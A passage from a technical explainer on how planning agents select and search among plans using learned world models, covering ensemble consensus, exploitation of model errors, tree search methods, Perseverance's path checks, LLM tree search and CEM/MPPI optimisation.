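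In the experiments, Lu and colleagues used an averaged version of the residual, which depends only on the correlation between predicted and real costs within each state. Reductions in this residual on the development pools had a rank correlation of 0.82 with improvements in selection on separate test pools, compared with 0.61 for reductions in squared prediction error. The difference between these correlations is uncertain because the 18 configurations come from only six starting models. A PushT recipe and the Cube recipe each lowered squared error by 23%. The PushT recipe lowered the residual by 19% and closed 57% of the gap between the original model's picks and those made from real outcomes. The Cube recipe lowered the residual by 3% and closed 8% of the gap.

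Min and colleagues found one way that training can lower a model's prediction error without improving its comparison of plans. A model that can't predict the direction in which an action will change the outcome can reduce its squared error by predicting that actions make little difference. In one of their PushT tests, further training shrank the predicted differences between plans from 71% to 25% of their true size, without clearly making the direction of those differences more accurate.

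The fixed pools also show the optimizer's curse. As Lu and colleagues added candidates, the plans chosen by real outcomes kept getting better, while the quality of those chosen by predicted outcomes levelled off. A larger pool contains more good plans, but also more mediocre ones whose predicted scores are too high by chance.

### Consensus among several models

The remedy that Lu and colleagues propose, Decision-Aligned Selection, scores each plan with three checkpoints, which are copies of the world model trained separately with different random seeds. It first standardises each checkpoint's costs across the candidates, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so that no checkpoint dominates. If $s_i(k)$ is the standardised cost that checkpoint $i$ gives plan $k$, the selector picks the plan with the lowest

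$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} s_i(k) \;+\; \beta\,\operatorname{std}_i\, s_i(k).$$

The first term is the average score across checkpoints, and the second penalises disagreement between them. Lower totals are better. Suppose three checkpoints give one plan −2.4, −0.3 and −0.3, and another −0.9, −0.8 and −1.0. The first plan has the better average, −1.0 against −0.9, but only because of one checkpoint's score. With $\beta = 1$, the value Lu and colleagues chose, the totals are about 0 and −0.8, so the second plan wins.

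On the test pools, this rule chose better than single checkpoints in 12 of the 18 configurations. The median gain was small, at 1.6% of the gap to picks made from real outcomes. A single model given the same total training, with three times as many updates as the ordinary checkpoints, chose better than them in only 6 configurations, apparently because it overfitted.

When the planner controlled the robot on PushT, it succeeded 88.0% of the time before the extra training, 89.6% with a single trained checkpoint and 92.0% with the consensus of three. A single checkpoint that sampled three times as many plans, to match the consensus's computation, reached 89.3%. Sampling more plans with one model also gives the search more chances to find that model's errors. PushT was the most favourable case, and the average gain across nine comparisons that Lu and colleagues specified in advance was 0.5 percentage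 points.

Consensus also takes longer, because every checkpoint has to roll out every plan. One planning call on Wall, another simulated task, took 74 seconds with three checkpoints and 24 seconds with one.

Its main limit is that averaging removes only the errors the checkpoints don't share. If the errors of different checkpoints have the same size $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the average of three has an error of

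$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{3}}.$$

Averaging three checkpoints would cut the error by 42% if their errors were independent. But on PushT, Lu and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.8 between checkpoints' errors on the best plans. At that correlation, three checkpoints cut the error by 7%, and an unlimited number would cut it by only 11%. Checkpoints from different training recipes shared less of their error and gave larger gains in all six pairs of model and task, although none of the six differences was statistically clear on its own.

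### Flaws that a search can exploit

Shared errors matter because, unlike lucky random errors, they remain when the agent draws new candidates, so a search can find the same flaw repeatedly. Suppose the drone's world model learned only from flights beside bridges and has no data on the gusts underneath. It will overestimate the remaining battery for every route that passes under the deck. In what is called model exploitation, a planner that resamples around its best-scoring routes will drift towards these routes, and will drift further the longer it searches.

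Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define exploitation as a reversed ranking. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in the real world $T$, and $J_{\hat{T}}(\pi)$ the total that the world model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat{T}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{T}}(\pi).$$

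Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that when an agent can vary its policy continuously, there is almost always a pair of policies that its model ranks in the wrong order, predicting more reward for the one that earns less in the real world. The only exceptions are models that rank all the policies correctly, and cases where every policy is equally good in either the model or the real world. The proof considers whether any small change to a policy raises the predicted reward and lowers the real one. If so, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings must agree throughout. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal in the model or in the real world does not avoid the problem. For a finite list of policies, there may be no reversal, but they found no general condition that guarantees this.

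A reversal may be too small to matter, so they also bound its size. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most $\delta$ in total variation, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The gap between two policies' expected discounted rewards can then change by at most about $\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$ from one world to the other, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the possible loss is 0.1, or 1% of the maximum total reward of 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes the agent look about ten times further ahead, it is 10, or 10% of the maximum of 100.

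A network's average error can hide flaws that could make a plan fail. In Wang and colleagues' grid world, trained networks with similar average errors could be consistently wrong about rare events that determined whether the plan worked.

The scoring formula can also have a systematic flaw that better predictions won't remove. Min and colleagues checked for this by replacing each predicted outcome with the real one and ranking the same plans again. With LeWorldModel, the rank correlation between score and physical result rose from 0.19 to 0.63 on PushT, and from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher, where a simulated arm moves to a target position. On Cube it stayed near zero, so the distance to the goal image was almost unrelated to where the block was. Lu and colleagues attributed few bad picks to the formula on any task, including Cube. The studies may disagree because Min and colleagues judged the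 order of all 300 plans, while Lu and colleagues judged only the top one.

### Ensembles, pessimism and familiar plans

An ensemble, such as the three checkpoints above, works best against errors caused by randomness in training. It does little to help the drone under the bridge, because three models trained on the same flights would all lack data on the gusts and would probably all overestimate the remaining battery.

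Pessimism lowers the score of any plan whose outcome is uncertain. The disagreement penalty is a mild form of this. MOReL, a 2020 method that learns from recorded data, treats highly uncertain moves as leading to a dead end, so plans that rely on them score poorly. Robust planning instead scores each plan by its worst result across a set of plausible world models.

All three versions can reject good plans along with bad ones. On the fixed pools, Lu and colleagues got better results without the disagreement penalty. Consensus alone beat single checkpoints in 16 configurations, but adding the penalty reduced that to 12 at $\beta = 1$ and 11 at $\beta = 2$. With the planner in control on PushT, the penalty instead raised success from 90.8% to 92.0%. They suggest that the penalty helps when the agent replans repeatedly, but they tested this on only one task. A penalty also needs some sign of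 uncertainty, which may be missing when models share the same errors and therefore agree.

Keeping to plans that resemble the training data helps guard against overrated plans without an uncertainty estimate for each one. A selector that chooses among eight or sixteen proposals from a trained policy has fewer chances to pick a plan that scores too high by mistake than a search over hundreds of samples, and the proposals mostly stay close to the world model's training data. ID-WM's penalty on unusual noise values is a related safeguard. The protection weakens if the designer trains the proposer to raise the selector's score, because the proposer can then learn to produce plans that the selector overrates.

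The result for nearly optimal policies implies that familiar plans can still be misranked, and restricting the search to them also excludes good unfamiliar plans. On variants of familiar tasks in the Meta-World tests, an unrestricted search did much better than choosing among a VLA's proposals. The world model was accurate enough over short rollouts for a wide search to work well. When its predictions are poor, a wide search can exploit more of its errors.

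## Tree search and pruning

The basic loop rolls out every candidate plan from start to finish, even if many of them begin with the same actions. When two drone routes both start by flying to the first pier, the world model predicts that leg twice, whereas a search tree stores the leg once so that both routes can share the prediction. The root of the tree is the current state, each branch is an action, and every other node is the state the world model predicts after the actions leading to it. A complete plan is a path from the root to the last level.

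With five options at each of four steps, there are $5^4 = 625$ complete plans, and rolling them out one by one takes 2,500 predictions. A tree takes one prediction for each node below its root, for a total of $5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780$, less than a third as many.

Language models save computation in the same way when several attempts share their opening steps. *R²-Searcher* (2026), which trains language models to look up information, estimates that branching off from existing attempts gives about 1.5 times as many complete attempts for the same computation. But attempts that share a beginning also share its mistakes. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that using fewer trees with more branches produces more attempts but explores a narrower range.

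Even with sharing, the tree grows fivefold with each step, reaching 488,280 nodes at eight steps. Larger searches therefore depend on pruning, or dropping branches without fully evaluating them. Pruning early saves the most. In the four-step tree, dropping one of the five first actions removes the 155 nodes below it, while dropping a node one step before the end removes only the five below it.

### Branch and bound

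Some branches can go without any risk of losing the best plan. Branch and bound finds them by working out the highest score that a partial plan could still reach:

1. Follow one path to the end and record its score as the best so far.
2. For each partial plan, calculate an upper bound, the score it would get if everything after it went as well as possible.
3. Drop the branch if its bound is no higher than the best score so far.
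4. Otherwise extend it, and update the record whenever a complete plan beats it.
5. Stop when no branches are left. The recorded plan is the best in the tree.

Suppose the bridge drone flies four legs, can photograph at most three piers on each, and has already found a route that covers nine piers and meets the battery limit. A partial route with two piers after two legs can cover at most $2 + 3 + 3 = 8$ piers, so the drone can safely drop it, along with the 30 nodes below it. The drone can also safely drop any route whose predicted charge falls below 20%, because charge never rises in flight and every way of completing the route would break the limit.

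How much pruning saves depends on how tight the bound is. If the drone could photograph five piers per leg, the same partial route might still cover all ten, and the search would have to keep it. Search order also matters, because finding a good complete plan early lets the search discard more of what follows.

A learned value function can't normally serve as the upper bound for pruning, because it estimates the likely outcome from a state rather than the best possible one. It will therefore be too low for some branches, and pruning them may discard the best plan. Even a valid bound guarantees only that pruning keeps a plan with the highest predicted score.

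### Beam search

Beam search limits the work per level but doesn't guarantee finding the highest-scoring plan. At each level, it scores all the nodes, keeps the best $W$, and extends only those. For a four-step plan with five options per step and $W = 3$, it scores 5 nodes on the first level and 15 on each of the next three, for a total of 50, compared with 780 for the full tree. For an eight-step plan, it scores 110 nodes instead of 488,280.

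Pruning loses the best plan whenever that plan looks poor early on, as with the detours in PushT. If three of the five first moves push the block a little closer to the target and the other two start to circle it, a beam of three scored by distance drops both circling moves. Every remaining plan then begins with a bad push. Widening the beam to five keeps all the first moves and raises the count to only 80 nodes, but the search can still drop the best plan at the next level.

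Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, stress that pruning in beam search is irreversible. When the scores are noisy or the candidates are similar, versions of one mistake can fill the beam, and the search can then only extend that mistake.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can return to a branch that it had neglected. It adds one node at a time, and each round, called a simulation, has four phases:

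1. **Selection.** Start at the root and follow the action with the highest priority at each node, until reaching an action that the search has not yet tried.
2. **Expansion.** Predict the state after that action and add it to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** Estimate how good the new state is.
4. **Backup.** Go back up the path to the root, raising the visit count of every action on it and updating each action's average value.

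Early versions of Monte Carlo tree search evaluated a position by playing random moves to the end of the game. AlphaZero, a 2018 DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi, uses a value function instead. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) gives the estimate for a newly tried action as $r + \gamma V(s')$, the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state. AlphaZero gets the reward and next state from the rules of the game, while MuZero predicts them with a learned world model.

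The priority in the selection phase comes from a formula known as PUCT. At state $s$, the search follows the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the simulations that took action $a$ from state $s$. The prior, $P(s,a)$, is the probability that a policy network gives to $a$ in $s$. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search took $a$ from $s$, and $c$ sets the weight on exploration. The proposer supplies $P$, which directs the search to plausible actions, while the selector relies on $Q$, which has more influence as simulations accumulate and the second term shrinks.

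Here is a node with 16 visits, counting the one that created it, and $c = 1$:

| Action | Prior $P$ | Visits | Average value $Q$ | Exploration term | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.20 | **0.75** |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The search follows B. If the new state it reaches has a value of only 0.25, B's average drops to 0.50, its priority drops to 0.68, and the next simulation goes to A. When the search budget runs out, AlphaZero chooses its real move according to the visit counts at the root. An action collects many visits only if its value stays high as the search explores further below it, so a single evaluation that is too high is not enough to get the action chosen.

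PUCT never permanently removes an action, but a low prior can have the same effect. AlphaZero counts the value of an untried action as zero. If the other actions have priorities around 0.5, an action with a prior of 0.001 isn't tried until the node has about 250,000 visits. A strong move may therefore never be simulated if the policy network assigns it a very low prior. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root to make such moves more likely to be tried.

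Without a prior, however, the search would spread its simulations over too many actions. UCT, an older selection rule, uses only values and visit counts. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that UCT has to try every action before it can compare them. Full-size Go has 362 actions, counting the pass, so a few hundred simulations would barely be enough to try each possible first move once.

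These programs also usually treat the world as deterministic, with one next state per action. For a drone in gusty wind, the same action can lead to many states, and a tree that includes them all grows much faster.

### Improving on the policy with few simulations

With few simulations, a search can choose a worse action than the policy network would have chosen alone. Danihelka and colleagues give an example with three actions whose true values are 0, 0 and 1, and whose probabilities under the network are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling from those probabilities yields 0.2 on average. A search that uses its only two simulations to try the two most probable actions, then picks one of them, yields 0.

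Their algorithm, Gumbel MuZero, draws the actions to try at random. For each action it samples a number $g(a)$ from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail, and adds it to the logarithm of the action's probability. It keeps the $m$ actions with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing $m$ different actions one after another with the network's probabilities. Once the search has estimated their values, it picks the action with the highest

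$$g(a) + \log P(a) + \sigma(Q(a)),$$

where $\sigma$ is any increasing function. In the example, the good action is among the two that the search tries 49% of the time, so the average result rises from 0.2 to nearly 0.49 if $\sigma$ gives the values enough weight.

On average, this never does worse than the network, provided the values are correct. Let $A$ be the action with the highest $g(a) + \log P(a)$. Always picking $A$ is equivalent to sampling from the network without search. If the search picks another action, $B$, then $B$ had a lower total than $A$ before the values were added, so $B$ must have a higher value. Every switch from $A$ is therefore an improvement. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which builds on this method for continuous actions, also makes the improvement conditional on reliable value estimates and correct backups.

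Value estimates are rarely exact, so the search has to evaluate promising actions more than once. Sequential halving decides how to spread the evaluations. It splits the budget equally over several rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each one. With $K$ candidates there are $\log_2 K$ rounds. *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) gives the number of evaluations per candidate in a round as

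$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{|S| \log_2 K} \right\rfloor,$$

where $N$ is the whole budget and $|S|$ is the number of candidates still in play. Sixteen candidates and 64 evaluations give four rounds of 16:

| Round | Candidates | Evaluations of each | Evaluations in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

The last two candidates get 15 evaluations each, whereas an equal split would give every candidate four. If the errors are independent, averaging 15 evaluations reduces the typical error to 26% of a single evaluation's error, and averaging four reduces it to 50%. The weak point is the first round, which eliminates half the candidates after one evaluation each and may eliminate the best one.

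In Gumbel MuZero, each evaluation is a simulation that starts with the candidate action and continues down the tree, so the surviving candidates also get a deeper search. Halving applies only at the root. Danihelka and colleagues argue that the root needs its own method because PUCT derives from a rule for gambling problems, in which every bad trial costs money. Bad trials in a simulation only use computation, and only the final choice matters at the root.

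"Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel" compares MuZero and Gumbel MuZero when trained with different numbers of simulations per move. The network learns from the results of the search, so it stops improving if the search is no better than the network. In 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 simulations or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned with two. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with four or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero learned with two. So few simulations leave no room for halving on Atari, so the gain there came from how the method samples and picks actions. With 400 simulations per move on full-size Go and chess, the Gumbel versions did at least as well as the originals but no longer had a large advantage.

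### Perseverance and the costly safety check

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, searches a small tree of paths with a very slow computer. According to *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020), a paper from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), each path is a turn followed by two arcs. There are 14 options for the turn and 11 for each arc, which gives $14 \times 11 \times 11 = 1{,}694$ paths.

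The rover first calculates a cost for every path, which takes little computation. A JPL research poster lists two of the cost's components, the time needed to drive and steer along the path and the distance left from its end to the goal. Checking whether the rover can drive the path safely takes much more computation. For this check, the rover uses an algorithm called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), which *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer et al., 2020) explains. For a given position and heading, ACE finds the highest and lowest ground in the area where each wheel could end up. From those heights it calculates limits on the rover's tilt and suspension angles, and from these the smallest possible gap between the rover's belly and the terrain. The areas grow along the path because wheel slip makes the rover's position less certain the further it drives.

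Perseverance's main processor runs at 133 MHz, and other tasks use about half of its capacity. One ACE check takes 10 to 20 milliseconds, and a path needs many checks along its length. Checking the whole tree would require over 22,000 checks and take more than three minutes. The rover plans its next move while it drives the current one, and a one-metre arc takes about 24 seconds at full speed. A complete check would therefore leave it standing still most of the time.

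The rover therefore sorts the paths by the score that takes little compute, lowest first, and runs ACE on each in turn until one passes. If that score is what the rover should minimise, no unchecked path can be better than the one that passed. The ranking rules out the remaining paths, as the bound does in branch and bound. McHenry and colleagues add that the rover re-evaluates the chosen move just before carrying it out, using a newer estimate of its position. If no path passes, the drive ends and people on Earth decide how to continue.

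The method is slow when many paths at the top of the list fail. The 2020 path-planning paper sets a limit of 275 checks, which take about three to six seconds, and calls exceeding it "overthinking". To reduce overthinking, it uses a network to predict from terrain heights where ACE will find a problem, and moves doubtful paths down the list. In simulated drives, this cut the overthinking rate from 20.0% to 7.1%. A deeper tree with some branches pruned did worse.

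*MLNav* (2022) tested learned ranking on terrain the rover recorded on two Martian days. The number of ACE checks fell from 284 to 42.7 on one day and from 271 to 28.3 on the other, while the paths stayed about as direct. The path must still pass the ACE check, so a bad prediction from the network wastes time or leads to a detour but doesn't make the rover accept a path that fails the check.

A cautious check can also prune safe paths. ACE does this because it assumes the worst case for every wheel. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) measured the effect in simulation by comparing ACE with a perfect collision check in the same tree search. With rocks on 10% of the ground, paths were nearly ideal with either check. At 20%, paths were 33% less efficient than ideal with ACE and 3% less efficient with the perfect check. The older check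 caused a 33% loss with rocks on only 10% of the ground.

The tree covers only the ground just ahead, and the longer route comes from Earth as a list of waypoints. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reports that generative AI produced the waypoints for two drives in December 2025, of 210 and 246 metres.

Language models can also rank options before checking them. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies systems that rank answers with an unreliable score that takes little compute, then send them to a resource-intensive verifier for the final decision. The score is useful because it indicates how likely an answer is to pass, just as Perseverance needs a ranking that puts passable paths near the top.

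### How accurate a language model's evaluator must be

Tree search with language models emerged in 2023. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) traces this approach to LLM-MCTS, in which a language model suggests actions and predicts their results while MCTS selects what to explore. RAP soon used a single language model to propose steps, predict states and help score them. On Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles, a 33-billion-parameter model using RAP beat GPT-4 using step-by-step reasoning without search.

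Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, asked how accurate the evaluator has to be for tree search to help. They compared best-of-K selection, which they call reranking, with a form of MCTS on writing database queries and short programs that solve school mathematics problems. To control the evaluator's accuracy, they built an artificial one that had access to the correct answer and returned the true score with a set probability and the reverse score otherwise.

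Reranking improved steadily as the evaluator became more accurate. Tree search did worse than reranking up to 80% evaluator accuracy, then improved sharply and outperformed it at 90%. With a perfect evaluator, tree search got 76.2% of queries right on Spider, one of the two query datasets, compared with 71.0% for reranking. Its lead on the other two datasets was not statistically significant.

Tree search needs a highly accurate evaluator because it acts on judgements of unfinished plans as well as finished ones, while reranking relies on one judgement of each finished plan. If a four-step search has to judge correctly at every step to stay on the right branch, an evaluator that is right 90% of the time keeps it there 66% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time keeps it there 41% of the time. MCTS can recover from some mistakes, but Chen and colleagues saw it commit to wrong partial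 programs that had received high scores.

The language models of the time mostly fell short. The query evaluator with the most preparation, a fine-tuned model that was also given each query's execution results, ranked a correct query above a wrong one in 88.5% of pairs on Spider. With this evaluator, reranking got 70.3% right and tree search got 67.5%. On the harder query dataset, tree search took 266 seconds per question, while reranking took 16.

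### Newer tests of the threshold

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports a similar result with a more specialised evaluator, a process reward model, which is a network trained to score each step of a mathematical solution. Across 23 sets of problems, using this model to choose the best of eight complete solutions gave an average accuracy of 72.7%. Beam search reached 71.9% and MCTS 71.2%, and both generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so a better selector could improve on all three results.

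The step scores were less reliable earlier in a solution, where they matter most to a tree search. Their correlation with whether the answer turned out correct was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. A search that always extended the partial solution with the highest score did very badly, at 46.0%. MCTS, which in this version used only the scores of finished solutions, had the best average rank among the tree searches.

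Xu and colleagues got better results by changing where in the tree the search uses its simulations. In long solutions, ordinary MCTS uses most of its simulations on the first few steps and then has to generate the rest of the solution in one pass, without guidance. Their method, Width-Limited Tree Search (WLTS), allows at most $W$ nodes per level. Once a level is full, the search can extend only nodes on that level or deeper ones, which pushes it towards the end of the solution. It can still go back to any of those nodes if its current branch starts to score badly.

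They compared the methods on mathematics, coding and logic problems, with a target of 16 finished answers each. The problems for the two models differ, so the last column is not comparable with the others:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, specialised evaluator | Llama 3.1 8B, judging itself | Qwen3 14B, judging itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 39.6% | 39.6% | 31.5% |
| Best of 16 | 54.3% | 40.2% | 38.8% |
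| Beam search | 56.9% | 42.5% | 40.7% |
| MCTS | 56.1% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| WLTS | 62.4% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The results in the middle column are the hardest to reconcile with a fixed threshold of 90%. Llama's evaluations of its own answers were so poor that choosing the best of 16 gained less than a point over a single answer, yet all three searches gained more. Xu and colleagues didn't measure the evaluator's accuracy as Chen and colleagues did, so the two studies can't be compared on the same scale.

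Part of WLTS's lead comes from two additions to the tree search. After finishing an answer, the full method deletes the other branches that share its opening, so the search can try different approaches. It also stops once enough finished answers agree, a form of voting that best-of-16 selection did not have. Without these additions, WLTS scored 41.7% with Qwen, about three points above best-of-16 and only half a point above MCTS, though it generated 21,000 tokens per problem to MCTS's 115,000. Deleting branches produced most of the remaining gain, which fits the earlier finding that candidates from one policy tend to fail together. In 10 of 60 solved cases from a mathematics competition, the search first reached a wrong final answer, then backtracked and found the correct one.

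Evaluator quality also seems to separate strong from weak models in *DisasterBench* (2026), which tests 14 models on planning sequences of tool calls. The strongest models did best with tree search. A Gemini model reached 73.4% with Tree of Thoughts, which searches over partial solutions, and GPT-5.4 reached 65.7% with RAP. Strong open models more often did best by reasoning step by step without search. The paper suggests that weaker models misjudge half-finished plans and that MCTS then amplifies these errors.

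Agents that operate software have shown larger gains. *Agent Alpha* (2026) uses MCTS to carry out tasks on a computer and succeeded in 64.3% of them, compared with 54.3% for an agent that used the same model, GPT-5-mini, and chose the best of three attempts. But *Agent Alpha* took 1,117 seconds per successful task, while the other agent took 313. The simpler agent could have made about ten attempts in that time, so the comparison doesn't show that tree search is the better use of the extra computation. Results can also depend strongly on the search budget. *WebOperator* (2025), a tree-search agent for websites, used GPT-4o and completed 24.4% of tasks with a budget of 5 steps, 42.7% with 10 and 54.6% with 20.

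An agent that has to imagine the results of its actions may also predict them wrongly. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews studies in which language models chose the right action far more often when they could see each candidate's true outcome. When a language model had to predict those outcomes, agents sometimes did worse than with no simulation. Tree search also remains uncommon in this field. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents for long tasks, found only nine works on search-based planning in its collection from 2024 to 2026, fewer than for any other approach to planning.

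## Refining plans in rounds between planner and selector

In best-of-K selection, the agent carries out the highest-scoring plan and discards the other scores, even though they also show which kinds of plan do well. A planner that works in rounds uses that information. It draws some candidates, scores them, draws the next ones close to those that scored best, and repeats. With 9,000 rollouts available, it might run 30 rounds of 300.

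Refining plans in rounds helps most when few of the first plans are good, as when the proposer samples long action sequences at random. The search can then start from plans that are right in a few places and improve their other steps.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) describes each number in the plan by a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, give the version that most planners with latent world models use:

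1. Start with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every number.
2. Draw $N$ plans from these Gaussians.
3. Roll each plan out and score it.
4. Keep the $K_e$ plans with the best scores, called the elites.
5. Refit each Gaussian to the elites and return to step 2.

If $a^{(i)}$ is the value of one number in elite $i$, the refit is

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{K_e}\sum_{i=1}^{K_e} a^{(i)}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{new}}^2 = \frac{1}{K_e - 1}\sum_{i=1}^{K_e}\left(a^{(i)} - \mu_{\text{new}}\right)^2.$$

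Suppose a drone has to choose its sideways speed for the next second, and 1.2 m/s would bring it exactly to its target. The score is minus the squared predicted distance from the target. Six draws give speeds of −1.2, −0.5, 0.1, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.6 m/s. The best two are 1.0 and 1.6, with scores of −0.04 and −0.16. The new mean is 1.3, the new variance is $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$, and the new standard deviation is 0.42. In the next round, about two thirds of the draws will fall between 0.88 and 1.72.

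An unlucky first round can end the search too early. If the best two draws had been 0.5 and 0.6, the new mean would be 0.55 and the standard deviation only 0.07. Later rounds would still move the mean towards 1.2, but the steps would shrink with the standard deviation, and the search would stop near 0.67 on average. Larger samples make this less likely. On PushT, Terver and colleagues draw 300 plans per round, keep 10 and run 30 rounds, and report that success depends heavily on such settings.

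After the last round, the agent executes the first actions of the mean $\mu$, which the selector may never have scored. This is usually harmless because the elites are nearly identical by then. But if half of them pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, following their average can steer the agent into the pillar.

### Weighting every sample

CEM gives every elite the same influence and ignores all other samples. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) gives each sample a weight that grows exponentially with its score $J^{(i)}$:

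$$w_i = \frac{e^{J^{(i)}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{J^{(k)}/\tau}}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \sum_i w_i\, a^{(i)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the best samples dominate. For the drone's six speeds, the weights are:

| Speed (m/s) | Score | CEM, two elites | MPPI, $\tau = 1$ | MPPI, $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | −5.76 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| −0.5 | −2.89 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 0.1 | −1.21 | 0% | 10.4% | 0% |
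| 0.6 | −0.36 | 0% | 24.3% | 3.0% |
| 1.0 | −0.04 | 50% | 33.5% | 74.5% |
| 1.6 | −0.16 | 50% | 29.7% | 22.4% |
| **New mean** | | **1.30** | **0.96** | **1.12** |

At a very high temperature, the new mean would be the plain average of all six speeds, 0.27. At a very low temperature, it would be the speed of the best-scoring sample, 1.0, even if that sample scored well partly by luck.

The planner in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* combines the two methods by picking elites and then weighting them exponentially. According to the paper, MPPI copes well when several different plans are good. The weights alone don't solve the pillar problem, though, because two routes with equal scores get equal weights and their average still hits the pillar.

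### Following the gradient

If the world model is a neural network, the planner can also use the gradient of the score, as the actor does in LeCun's design. It then needs no samples around the plan and can move the plan directly uphill, with step size $\eta$:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a + \eta\, \nabla_a J(a).$$

For the drone, the gradient is $2(1.2 - a)$. Starting from 0 with $\eta = 0.25$, the speed goes to 0.6, 0.9, 1.05 and on towards 1.2. With $\eta = 1$, it alternates between 2.4 and 0 forever.

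A gradient also contains information only about the plan's immediate surroundings. Terver and colleagues compared gradient descent with CEM and with Nevergrad, a software library that chose a related sampling method which narrows more slowly than CEM. The table gives success rates with their best world models:

| Task | CEM | Nevergrad | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83.9% | 72.7% | 17.7% |
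| Wall (two rooms and a door) | 78.8% | 35.4% | 1.1% |
| PushT | 70.2% | 48.0% | 9.1% |
| Meta-World, reach | 58.2% | 29.3% | 55.3% |
| Meta-World, reach past a wall | 41.6% | 21.0% | 39.7% |
| RoboCasa, reach | 25.4% | 30.5% | 0.0% |
| RoboCasa, place | 30.7% | 36.9% | 10.5% |

Gradient descent nearly matched CEM on the Meta-World tasks, where the arm can usually get closer to the goal with every move. With DINO-WM, an earlier world model, it beat CEM on the plain reaching task, by 62.2% to 44.8%. Gradient descent failed on tasks that need a detour. On Wall, the agent pushed against the dividing wall instead of going round through the door, or drifted to the edge of the image and stayed there. Terver and colleagues added a little random noise after each step to help plans escape such dead ends, but it wasn't enough. The Nevergrad method narrows its search more slowly, which seems to have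 made it less precise on PushT, where a pusher that is slightly off misses the block altogether. On the RoboCasa tasks, Nevergrad did slightly better than CEM without any tuning, but the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

One advantage of gradient search is speed. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) reports timings at default settings in which gradient search is roughly fifty times faster per planning call than CEM, and MPPI is nearly four times faster than CEM. The defaults don't give each method the same number of rollouts, so part of the difference comes from the settings.

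### Why more rounds can stop helping

A search can be too narrow from the first round. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found this in published tests of DINO-WM and two other world models. DINO-WM predicts five small actions at a time, and the standard CEM planner draws each of the five independently, so random pushes in different directions largely cancel out. The average of five draws has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, compared with 0.89 for the average over five actions in the PushT training data. Most of the plans sampled therefore jitter without moving far.

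Yin and colleagues instead drew one value for each block of five actions and used it for all five, leaving the world models, the scores and the number of rollouts unchanged. Over 1,188 attempts, failures fell from 135 to 61. The search, not the world model, therefore caused at least 55% of the original failures, or at least 38% after allowing for sampling error. On Wall, the new sampling removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, while switching to a newer prediction network removed only 2. An engineer who saw only the success rates might have tried to improve the wrong part.

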